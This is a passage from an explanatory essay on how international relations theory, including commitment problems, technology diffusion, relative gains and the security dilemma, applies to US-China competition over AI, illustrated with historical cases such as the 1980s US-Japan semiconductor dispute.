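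The two states in the example understand each other perfectly, neither is greedy, and both would like to avoid the harm a confrontation would cause. In Fearon's words, the leader "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger, rather than an attack by that rival.

Fearon illustrates this with Germany in 1914. German leaders worried that Russia's army was growing quickly and that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, where it could destabilise Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have been willing to promise restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have enforced the promise. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, though the fear made them more willing to risk war.

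*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that the danger comes from power shifts that are both large and rapid. In its model, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps by Δ from one round to the next. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. If fighting destroys half, no jump is large enough. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can buy off its rival a little at a time.

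Concessions can shift power too. Fearon gives the example of 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny Finnish islands near Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Selling advanced AI chips raises a similar problem, because the buyer may be in a stronger position at the next negotiation. But Powell's analysis suggests that a concession is dangerous only if it shifts power sharply, and a single shipment of chips is unlikely to do that.

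A rising power can sometimes avoid a clash by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which made the rivals less tempted to attack. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be for the faster-growing country to accept limits that its rival could verify.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro add that large shifts in power usually come from deliberate investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. A leading power that can see the investment can often stop it with a threat alone, so war becomes a danger mainly when the leading power can't tell whether its rival is investing. By this reasoning, secret AI projects are more dangerous than visible ones. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces Debs and Monteiro's work for general readers.

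### Applying the commitment problem to AI

AI would create this kind of commitment problem if it gave one country a sudden and lasting advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's reasons for war apply to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and that the commitment problem matters more.

If the United States were about to gain superintelligence, China might have a reason to attack even though it was behind, because it would fear a peace in which the United States was much more powerful. American policymakers who worry only about being overtaken may therefore miss a danger that arises from their own success. To attack, Beijing would also have to believe that the breakthrough was close, that it would bring lasting power and that an attack could stop it, and all of these are uncertain.

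Whether a leader should confront a rival early depends on whether the advantage it gains will last. The third row of the table shows that confronting is a poor choice if it secures the prize only for a while. Chinese companies have been a few months behind on models, so the leader would probably have to repeat a confrontation that only delayed them. Confrontation might achieve more in chips, where leads last longer. A cost of 15 fits a trade dispute better than a war between nuclear powers.

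### Why technology brings the clash forward

Power transition theorists mostly look at overall strength, but a leader can feel threatened by a rival's technology long before the two are equally strong. Kennedy and Lim (2018), in *The innovation imperative*, explain why this happens between the United States and China. At first, a poor country can grow by moving people from farms to factories and adopting technology that others invented. Those gains shrink as wages rise and the country starts to catch up with the most advanced economies. Its companies must then create new products and processes, or growth will stall in the middle-income trap described earlier.

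A rising power can get the technology it needs by making it, trading for it or taking it. Making it includes government research and support for domestic companies. Trading for it includes buying equipment, licensing patents, investing in foreign companies and hiring people from abroad. Taking it includes spying and copying without permission. By American accounts, China has used all three to advance in AI, though Beijing disputes that it has taken technology.

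This alarms the leader partly because the same technology can strengthen a rival's armed forces. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes an American example in *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?* (2025, in Chinese). The Pentagon's Project Maven used machine learning to analyse images, which raised the number of targets its users could identify from about 30 an hour to 80. The leader may also lose influence over technical standards and other international rules as more countries depend on its rival's products. Standards therefore matter to governments even when they bring companies little money.

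The rising power also has reasons for alarm. If the leader restricts sales, the rising power has to make or take more of what it needs, and its efforts to do so can persuade the leader that the restrictions were justified. Cai points out that Huawei developed its own Ascend AI chips after American measures cut off its supplies. To Beijing this looks like a reasonable response to a threat, but to Washington it can look like the growth of a rival chip industry.

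*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a conceptual paper on an American Political Science Association preprint site, applies Organski's theory directly to AI. It criticises scholars for usually treating AI as a separate capability or as a matter for one sector. The paper argues that AI affects all the sources of power in the theory (population, the economy and political capacity) because it is a general-purpose technology. Such technologies, including electricity, raise productivity across many industries after a long period of adoption.

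AI might, for instance, do some of the work that China's shrinking labour force no longer can, or raise output per worker in the United States. It might also help a government collect taxes and provide services. Whether China reaches near-equality would then depend more on how AI changes growth than on which company currently has the best model. Scholars of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, think wide adoption matters most. The paper offers a way to think about AI and power but does not estimate how large these effects will be.

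India faces the same innovation imperative, and China is one of the countries ahead of it. India must also decide how much technology to make itself and how much to buy from China, which it regards as a rival. Because India is well behind China in AI and unlikely to overtake it soon, Beijing has less reason to fear India's progress than Washington has to fear China's.

### How power can shift peacefully

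Governments differ in how much they care about the future, and David Edelstein argues in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that this explains why leading powers often help rising ones for decades. Trade with a growing country brings benefits now, while the threat from it is distant and uncertain, so a leader focused on the near term cooperates. The rising power expects to be stronger later, so it has good reason not to provoke anyone yet. Cooperation tends to break down when the leader begins to worry about the long term. American trade with China after the Cold War, followed by the turn to rivalry in the 2010s, fits this pattern well.

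In the earlier example, if the leader values the second period at half its full worth, confronting now is worth 105 and waiting is worth up to 117.5, so it waits. With the same probabilities and costs, it confronts only if it values the second period at more than about 78 percent of its full worth. A short-sighted leader can therefore be more peaceful than a far-sighted one, although waiting may leave its successors in a weaker position. AI could work against cooperation in this respect, because a government that expects decisive advances within a few years will treat the long term as close and so give it more weight.

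Kai He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, argue in the Chinese Journal of International Politics that the transition between the United States and China can be peaceful. They consider American relative decline inevitable and distinguish three ways in which international order can change:

- In a *systemic* transition, the distribution of power among the great powers changes.
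- In an *institutional* transition, the main international rules and organisations change. China gaining votes at the International Monetary Fund would not be enough, but China leading the Fund and lending without conditions would.
- In a *systems* transition, the kinds of actors that hold power change. AI might cause this by strengthening companies, wealthy individuals and private organisations.

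Their case for a peaceful systemic transition rests mainly on nuclear weapons. Each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, which makes a direct war between them enormously costly. In the last row of the table, the cost is high enough (70) that the leader prefers to wait even if it will get nothing later. They add that current military technology favours defence, whereas belief in a quick victory encouraged European leaders in 1914, and that smaller states now have more influence. They expect rivals to compete more often through trade, international organisations and informal groups such as the G20 than through war.

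Nuclear deterrence is the strongest part of this argument, though it does not prevent smaller conflicts. The article argues that a major war between the two powers is unlikely but accepts that large regional wars remain possible, perhaps over Taiwan. Scholars dispute whether new weapons favour defence. The article also cites the end of the Cold War as a recent peaceful transition, but the challenger collapsed in that case, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a challenger keeps growing.

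AI could undermine the argument if one country alone gained a foolproof offensive weapon. Kai He and colleagues think this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly. If they are right, China's rapid catch-up in AI makes a war-winning American monopoly less likely, though it also adds to American fears of decline.

Cai reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that AI both strengthens rivalry and ties the rivals together. AI adds to the power of states that have the best chips, write the technical standards and shape what people around the world believe. But neither the United States nor China can produce everything it needs for AI. By Cai's account, the United States and its allies control more than 90 percent of the supply of equipment for making advanced chips, while American companies want access to China's huge market. The two countries also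 share security risks and a community of researchers. Cai calls this "symbiotic competition" and thinks these ties make a simple slide into confrontation unlikely.

Interdependence has not always kept the peace. European countries traded heavily with one another before going to war in 1914. Interdependence can also let a government threaten to restrict its rival's supplies, as American limits on chips and Chinese limits on rare earths have shown, so both countries are now trying to depend less on each other. Cai recommends that China build up its own technology while taking part in global governance and working with other countries. This is sensible advice for a country that has lost access to important supplies, but greater self-reliance will weaken the economic ties that Cai counts on.

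## What do earlier contests for technological leadership show?

Powers usually rise because their economies grow faster than others, and since the eighteenth century new technology has driven much of that growth. Scholars disagree about how a country turns technology into a lasting lead. One school thinks the winners invented and dominated the most important new industries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the winners put new technology to work across the whole economy faster than their rivals. If Ding is right, having the best AI model for a few months matters less than many officials think.

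### Two explanations

The older view is *leading-sector theory*. Robert Gilpin set out one version in the 1970s and 1980s, and George Modelski and William Thompson developed another in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s. The companies that create one have few foreign competitors at first, so they earn high profits and export a lot. They can spend these profits on the next invention, and their government can tax them to pay for armed forces. Eventually foreigners learn to make the same goods, and the advantage fades. Modelski and Thompson linked the rise and fall of leading powers to waves of innovation lasting about fifty years each.

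Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies. As Ding and Dafoe explain in *Engines of Power* (2021), economists consider a technology general-purpose if it has room to keep improving, has uses in many industries and works best in combination with other inventions.

Electricity passes all three, and its history shows why the benefits can take so long. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove its machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little. The main gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines to suit the work. This change required better machine tools, power stations and engineers who understood the new system.

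A modest improvement across many industries can raise national productivity more than a large improvement in one. Suppose a new industry makes up 5 percent of the economy and raises its productivity by 6 percent a year. It adds about 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth. A technology that raises productivity by only 1 percent a year, but in industries covering 60 percent of the economy, adds 0.6 points. A supporter of leading-sector theory could reply that the new industry will grow, and that at 15 percent of the economy it would add 0.9 points if its productivity kept rising at the same pace.

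| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the main gains arrive | Early, soon after the invention | Late, often after several decades |
| Source of advantage | A near-monopoly on innovation in a few new industries | Faster and wider use of a general-purpose technology |
| Breadth of growth | A few industries grow very fast | Many industries improve |
| Institutions that help | Elite laboratories and close ties between the state and key companies | Broad engineering education and ties between universities and ordinary companies |

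Diffusion matters in both theories. Gilpin worried that technology spreading abroad weakens the leader, while Ding is mainly interested in how it spreads at home.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

*From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, points out that the spinning jenny and the water frame date from the 1760s, but British productivity and industrial output did not begin to rise steeply until decades later. This delay fits poorly with the familiar account of the first industrial revolution, which focuses on inventors such as James Watt and the booming cotton industry.

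Ding gives more credit to iron machinery, which spread gradually through many British industries. France and the Netherlands had able inventors too, but Britain had more people who could install, run and repair the new machines. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, Ding stressed the average level of technical skill over individual genius. Institutions such as mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people, helped to spread that skill.

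The delay fits Ding's theory better than the idea that one invention quickly brings national leadership. The cotton industry is harder to separate from mechanisation, since cotton mills were among the biggest users of the new machines. In a podcast from the Brussels think-tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that the book tries to explain only how technology helped make Britain the most productive economy, not everything about the country's rise.

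### The United States overtakes Britain, 1870 to 1914

In the late nineteenth century, Germany looked like Britain's most dangerous challenger in science. It had excellent research universities and dominated the new chemical industry. Yet the United States became the leading economy, first by size and then by productivity.

Ding's explanation is the "American system of manufactures". American factories used specialised machine tools to make parts that would fit any product of the same model, so workers no longer had to file each part by hand. The method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Land-grant universities, which states founded with the proceeds of federal land, trained mechanical engineers across the country. American companies also used basic chemical processes in more industries than German companies, even though German chemists made more of the discoveries.

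This is probably Ding's best evidence that a country can lead without inventing the most. But the United States also had a far larger home market than Britain and plentiful raw materials, which made mass production more profitable there, so engineering schools don't fully explain its lead.

The case also complicates the popular comparison between AI and electricity. Most of the productivity gains from electric factories came in the 1920s, after the United States had already overtaken Britain. Ding therefore relies on interchangeable parts to explain the change in leadership. Electricity is better evidence of how slowly such technologies raise productivity.

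### Japan's challenge, 1960 to 2000

By the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and were taking over important parts of the chip market. The American share of the market for DRAMs, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on, fell from 70 to 20 percent between 1978 and 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75 percent (Irwin 1996, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*). One poll in the late 1980s found more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union as a threat to national security.

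Japan did not overtake the United States, although leading-sector theory suggests it should have. Japan's total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, reached about 90 percent of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that Japan fell behind in using computers, especially in services. American universities created computer science departments quickly and trained large numbers of programmers, many of them immigrants. Japan's more centralised universities built a few excellent centres but trained too few people elsewhere. Ding also tested whether the pattern held beyond the great powers by comparing many countries statistically, and found support for a link between software education and the spread of computers.

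David Kang offers a simpler explanation in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). He argues that Japan was too small to match the American economy. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, though about half is more accurate for 1990. Even at half, the average Japanese person would have had to produce twice as much as the average American for the two economies to be the same size.

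Ding replies that Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. These figures are inconsistent on a single measure, because a country with half the population and 85 percent of the output per person would have a little over 40 percent of the total output. The 71 percent probably reflects the strong yen of the mid-1990s. Kang's point about size therefore still holds, but it does not explain why Japanese productivity stalled, which is the question Ding set out to answer.

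Japan's financial crisis is another possible cause. Share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, leaving banks with bad loans and companies with less money for new equipment. The slump may have partly caused the slow adoption of computers. Ding accepts that economic policy played a part.

### What the cases imply for AI

If AI follows the earlier pattern, the country whose hospitals, factories and small businesses learn to use it well will gain most. Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed to do this than China, despite China's rising output of papers and patents, mainly because it had a stronger base of software engineers and its companies used digital technology more widely. Ding recommends training many more ordinary AI engineers, including at community colleges, and helping small companies learn from advanced ones. Ding also thinks the United States harms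 itself by turning away Chinese students, who have added to its supply of engineers.

China has since made adoption the centre of its own policy, through the AI+ Initiative described earlier. It may also benefit from technology that others invent, as the United States did. Likewise, an American company that builds a good product on a Chinese open-weight model gets much of the benefit.

Ding's theory is more encouraging for India than leading-sector theory. India has little chance of dominating the market for the best models soon, but it has many programmers and could apply models made elsewhere. The theory also gives India a reason to be careful about shutting out Chinese technology that its companies could use.

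The reviewers in the roundtable found Ding's history more convincing than its use as a guide to the future. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but objects that people can usually recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread. Ding answers that researchers can use some early signs. One method counts how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary.

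Drezner also criticises the theory for leaving out politics. Governments must choose who pays for adoption and who loses from it, and the benefits may arrive decades after the politicians have left office. Ding partly agrees, noting that policies that spread a technology widely benefit many scattered groups, which lobby less effectively than one favoured industry. Ding suspects that decentralised education systems respond better to new demands for skills, but leaves that for others to test. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, raise the related problem that Ding does not specify in advance which kinds of schools and training will work, so it is tempting to call them effective only because the technology spread.

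The hardest objection to Ding's theory is that AI may spread much faster than earlier technologies. Ding expects delays of decades because the steam engine, electricity and computers all had them. But AI reaches users through computers and networks they already have, so nobody has to build the equivalent of a power grid first. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers quickly and help spread itself. An AI agent might rewrite a company's software and train its staff, which is some of the work that engineers do in Ding's theory.

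Speed of access is only part of adoption, though. Schneider recalls the historian Elting Morison's account of ironworkers, who could have switched to steel by 1857 but resisted for decades because it threatened their skills and standing. Doctors, lawyers and civil servants may defend their jobs in the same way, and laws can also slow change. A company can give every employee an AI model within a week and still take years to reorganise its work around it.

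If AI removed most of these delays, the country with the best models and the most compute could turn an early lead into faster growth across its economy. Leading-sector theory would then be a better guide than it was for computers. Ding's evidence would still suggest that a country needs wide adoption to gain economic leadership, but adoption might take fewer engineers and less time.

The evidence so far concerns economic power, but a government can build a dangerous weapon without spreading technology through its economy, as the Soviet Union did. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to change armed forces broadly but slowly, and to favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. This may hold for most military uses of AI. It seems less likely to hold for a single system for hacking or designing weapons, because a small, well-funded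 team could use it.

### How the United States treated Japan

Many Americans in the 1980s saw Japan's success as a security problem even though Japan was an ally. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, warned that Japanese economic strength would eventually become military power. In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, Borrus and Zysman (1991) argued that the loss of technological leadership would soon weaken American power abroad.

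The most bitter dispute was over memory chips. American chipmakers complained that their Japanese rivals were dumping chips, or selling them below a fair price, and that Japan bought few foreign chips. In 1984 American companies made 83 percent of chip sales in the United States and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan. Irwin notes that the American companies had no direct proof of illegal barriers, and that Japanese companies had similar trouble getting American distributors to sell their chips.

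American chipmakers' position worsened in 1985, when demand for personal computers fell and the memory market shrank by 60 percent. Of the American companies that made memory chips to sell to others, all but Texas Instruments and Micron left the DRAM business. Japan was only partly to blame, since three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue that year came from weaker demand, and Japanese companies had heavy losses too.

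In a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop dumping semiconductors there and elsewhere. A secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Japan's trade ministry had little legal power to make companies comply, and results came slowly. In 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods. According to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), this was the first and largest retaliation of its kind against Japan since the war.

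The 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement helped Japanese chipmakers more than it hurt them. Their ministry made them cut production, which raised prices, and by some reports they earned $1.2 billion from one type of memory chip in 1988. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, explains why the agreement's price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese companies made about 90 percent of the memory chips, so most of the extra profit went to them. The floor also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign competitors.

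American computer makers formed their own lobby in 1989, and the two governments dropped the dumping rules for the American market when they renegotiated their chip agreement in 1991. Foreign companies did reach 20.2 percent of the Japanese chip market at the end of 1992. Irwin thinks that pressure from the Japanese ministry probably helped, but gives the agreement little credit for the recovery of the American chip industry, which had moved from memory to microprocessors. The agreement had in effect made computers more expensive in the United States, whose main advantage, by Ding's account, was its wide use of computers. This is a warning for any government that protects one part of a technology at the expense of its users, including through today's limits on chip sales.

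In a 1991 study, *Do Relative Gains Matter?*, the political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared three other disputes with Japan and found that American policy varied considerably among them.

- **Fighter aircraft.** Japan wanted to build its own fighter, the FSX, rather than buy another American one. The Reagan administration persuaded it to develop the aircraft jointly, starting from the American F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department feared that Japan would use what it learned to build airliners. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the deal, secured a firmer share of the work for American companies and limited the software that Japan would receive.
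- **Satellites.** Japan reserved government satellite purchases for its own companies so that they could learn the business. Washington threatened trade sanctions, and in 1990 Japan let foreign companies bid for satellites that were not experimental.
- **High-definition television.** American companies and members of Congress wanted public money to stop Japan from dominating the next generation of televisions. The Bush administration refused, largely because its senior officials opposed that kind of industrial policy.

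American officials worried about Japan's gains in all three industries, but in television, other officials who believed strongly in free markets blocked a response. The United States still did well in television. Supporters of intervention, including Rhonda Crane, had warned that choosing the wrong television system could damage the economy and national security, because many other industries were linked to television. But Japan had invested in a partly analogue system, and in 1990 the American company General Instrument proposed a fully digital one, which made the Japanese approach look outdated.

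People often misjudge which technologies matter. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), Ding and Dafoe argue that American lists of "critical technologies" during the rivalry with Japan led to poor industrial policy and distorted estimates of Japan's strength. They call a technology strategic only if it matters to the whole country in ways that companies acting alone would neglect. This can happen because early producers build an advantage that rivals can't easily overcome, because the technology benefits many other industries, or because the country depends on foreign suppliers it could not replace. Dependence on Japanese suppliers was a weak reason for the United States to protect its memory chip industry, since Japan's high prices soon brought South Korean companies into the market.

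### Restricting and helping Moscow

The United States was much harsher towards the Soviet Union. From 1949 to 1994 it and its allies agreed, through a committee called CoCom, on goods that they would not sell to communist countries. The arrangement depended on the allies, who did not always cooperate. In 1982 European governments refused to obey American orders to stop supplying equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline, and Washington withdrew the orders within months. A few years later American officials learned that Japan's Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping quieter submarine propellers.

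It is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed to Soviet decline, because the Soviet economy struggled to use even its own inventions. The Soviet Union spent heavily on research, trained large numbers of scientists and launched the first satellite. Ding, in *Research*, a summary of his own publications, treats the country as a case of strong innovation and weak diffusion. A 1969 CIA report reached a similar conclusion. Central planners could direct resources to a single large project but were poor at spreading computers through thousands of enterprises.

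Yet the Americans also helped their enemy keep its nuclear weapons safe. A warhead that went off by accident, or that a rogue officer fired, could have started a war that neither government wanted. Early safeguards included coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without permission. Ding compared four occasions when the United States could have shared nuclear safety and security technology.

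| Possible recipient | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |

Many scholars explain decisions about helping another country protect its nuclear weapons by the giver's motives, such as concern about political damage at home or fear that the help would spread nuclear weapons. Ding argues that the nature of the technology also matters. An engineer can explain a basic device to foreigners without revealing much about the weapon it protects. A complex device requires *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. To pass it on, scientists from both sides must work closely together, and they need to trust that they can do so without giving away secrets.

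The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange provided this kind of contact. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together under the agreement from 1994 to 2007. Scientists at American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began to meet in the 1990s, but their contacts collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear spying. These cases fit Ding's explanation, but they also fit the view that political distrust determines whether rivals cooperate.

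The Russian exchange is weaker evidence about rivals than the sharing of 1961 to 1963. Russia in 1994 was poor, in decline and for the moment on good terms with Washington, which worried more about Russia losing control of its warheads than about a Russian challenge. The earlier sharing took place during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, while the trade restrictions remained in force, so it is closer to the situation of a leading power facing a strong rival. Only basic technology was shared, but the case shows that a government can help a rival reduce the risk of an accident while withholding what would make that rival stronger.

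Even that distinction is imperfect, because a rival with safer weapons may feel able to keep more of them ready to fire. The line could be harder to draw for AI, since a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army. The record of nuclear cooperation with China is also discouraging. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

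### How much did Japan's alliance matter?

The contrast between Japan and the Soviet Union suggests that an alliance makes rivalry milder. Japan hosted American troops, and Amelia Porges, a former American trade lawyer, describes an arrangement dating from the occupation after 1945 in which the United States would be Japan's protector and main export market. American officials might fear that Toshiba would ruin an American company, but they had little reason to fear a Japanese attack.

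The alliance between the United States and Japan did not stop their semiconductor dispute, and it seems to have helped Washington win. Irwin writes that Japan gave in to avoid American penalties. A country that depends on the leader for both protection and markets has few ways to retaliate, so the alliance limited how far the rivalry could go and made it easier for Washington to demand concessions.

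The calming effect of the U.S.-Japan alliance weakened as the Soviet threat receded. In 1989, calls for a tougher line on Japan became mainstream in Washington, while critics in Tokyo urged Japan to say no to American demands. The two governments had mostly kept defence and trade apart, but a dispute over fighter aircraft linked them. *The U.S.-Japan Security Relationship After the Cold War*, a RAND report, examines how the separation of defence and trade came under strain once Americans began to treat industrial competitiveness as part of their security.

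Other explanations are hard to rule out. Japan was a democracy, had no nuclear weapons and had a much smaller population than the United States. Its growth also stalled before it could overtake, so nobody knows whether the alliance would have survived a Japan that kept rising. Britain's experience with the United States suggests that a formal alliance isn't essential. The two countries had none in the 1890s, yet Britain gave way in several disputes as American power grew, partly because it was more worried about Germany.

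China shares few of the features that made Japan an easy rival for the United States. It has nuclear weapons and more than four times America's population, and it does not rely on American protection. When the United States limited China's access to chips, China could respond by restricting rare earths, whereas Japan mostly gave way to American pressure in the 1980s. India's dependence on Chinese parts and equipment gives China some of the economic leverage that the United States once had over Japan. But India and China have no alliance like the one that made Japan more willing to accept such leverage, and their armies face each other across a disputed border.

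## When does a rival's larger gain make cooperation a bad bargain?

Both the United States and Japan gained from their trade in the 1980s, but many Americans objected that Japan was gaining more. The same objection arises when a leading power considers selling technology to a country that is catching up, because a sale can make both countries better off and still shrink the leader's advantage. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much a state should care about its rival's share of the gains.

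### Absolute and relative gains

A state's *absolute gain* from a deal is how much better off the deal makes it. Its *relative gain* is that gain compared with its partner's. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and other scholars, whom critics called neoliberal institutionalists, assumed that states care mainly about absolute gains. They accepted that no world government can make states keep their promises, so they saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. They thought international organisations could help by making cheating easier to notice.

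The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that cheating is not the only obstacle to cooperation. A partner that keeps every promise may still gain more, and may later use its extra strength against the state that helped it. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care more about not falling behind than about getting ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that states compete to protect their relative power because they can't count on help from others, not because they want to dominate.

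Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, k is how much the state minds falling behind, and U is what the deal is worth to it. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies and larger between adversaries.

Suppose a deal gives the leading power 4 and the rising power 6, and k is the weight each puts on the gap between their gains. The deal is worth 4 − 2k to the leader, which refuses once k exceeds 2, and 6 + 2k to the rising power, which always accepts. Multiplying both gains by ten would not change either decision, because the leader's limit depends on the ratio between the gains, not their size.

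Lieshout (1992) pointed out in *Neo-institutional realism* that this formula is milder than Grieco's own description of it. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. But under the formula, if k is 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts.

Lieshout's other objection, which matters more for AI, is that the formula assumes nothing would change for either side without a deal. A state facing certain destruction by an enemy would join an alliance even if its ally gained far more. Similarly, a leader that refuses to sell does not stop its rival from getting the technology elsewhere. If the rising power could gain 3 from another supplier or its own factories, refusing would leave the leader with no gain and 3 behind, which is worth −3k. The deal is worth 4 − 2k, so it is better at any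 value of k. If the rising power could gain only 1 elsewhere, the leader would refuse once k exceeded 4. A government deciding whether to sell to a rival therefore needs to know how well the rival could do without the sale.

The leader can also ask for better terms. If the rising power handed over 1 of its 6, each side would get 5 and k would no longer matter. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China for a fee of 25 percent on all sales. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Trump of "selling out" national security, according to Babic and Wong. The fee evens out the financial gains, but it does little to address those critics' worry about what China could do with the chips.

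### When a gap becomes dangerous

Grieco's formula does not explain why a state would have a high or low k. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that k depends on a state's circumstances, not its preferences. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares this with how economists study firms. A monopolist and a firm with many competitors both want profit, but they behave differently because they face different conditions.

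The states in Powell's model want only to be as well off as possible. A state worries about a rival's larger gain only if the rival could later use it to win by force. Cooperation can break down when the expected losses from war are low enough that a state might choose to fight, but the same unequal deal is acceptable when those losses are too high.

In the example, the leader gets 4 from the deal and falls 2 behind. Suppose the two countries may later fight over something worth 10. If falling behind lowers the leader's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, it loses 1 on average, and the deal is still worth making. If its chance falls by 50 points, it loses 5 and should refuse. These losses correspond to k = 0.5 and k = 2.5, below and above the limit of 2. If war would be so damaging that neither country would start one, the loss is zero.

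AI would make unequal deals more dangerous if a lead in AI made it possible to win a war between nuclear powers. James Fearon doubts that a lead would do this. In Perry World House's collection on the race to AGI, he argues that even a country with a huge lead could not reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear force in one strike or build a perfect defence against it. Nobody could fully test such a plan, and the other side could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain this ability might still attack first.

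Nuclear weapons reduce the danger of unequal gains but don't remove it, because a stronger government can still cut off supplies or pressure smaller neighbours.

Relative gains are also hard to avoid when two countries divide something fixed. The 2024 essay gives the example of a settlement between China and India in which China kept what it already had and India got less than it wanted. The goodwill that followed did not change the division. Trade in AI, by contrast, can create new benefits for both sides, but countries still have to divide market share and seats on standards committees.

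### More than two countries

Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose the deal gives the leader 4 and the rising power 6, while Europe takes no part and gains nothing. The leader loses 2 relative to the rising power but gains 4 relative to Europe. If it cares equally about its position against each of them, the deal improves its position overall, and the deal worsens it only if more than two-thirds of its concern is about the rising power.

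Other countries also limit what a refusal can achieve. If American companies stop selling to China, European ones may replace them, and the United States would then lose ground to both. India faces a similar problem as a buyer. If it turns down Chinese technology, its companies may fall behind competitors in countries that accept it.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. Snidal responded with another proof that did not rely on those assumptions. *Relative Gains Concerns* (Mosher 2003) also disputes Snidal's result, partly because of how the models measure a state's concern about relative gains.

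Snidal's argument fits some parts of the AI industry better than others. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so the frontier is close to the two-country case, where concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most. American officials also seem to worry far more about China than about Europe or India. Many more countries use AI and sell products built on it, so an unequal deal in those areas should matter less.

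China and India differ in how much they care about each other's gains. China mostly compares itself with the United States, so a deal from which India gained more would do China little harm and might strengthen its position against the United States. India has more reason to worry about China's gains, because China is the stronger country on its border. By this reasoning, India should be more reluctant to cooperate, even when the two countries gain equally.

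### The security dilemma

Two states can also fail to cooperate when neither wants to exploit the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation. A person who puts bars on the windows becomes safer without endangering anyone, but a state that builds up its armed forces to protect itself usually becomes more able to attack others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and it saw Germany's growing fleet as aimed at Britain. The British often overlooked that their own navy could seize Germany's colonies and trade.

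In AI, a project with no military purpose can have the same effect. DeepMind, a Google company, made AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. Chinese military researchers saw a connection between DeepMind's abilities and those of the United States more broadly, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026).

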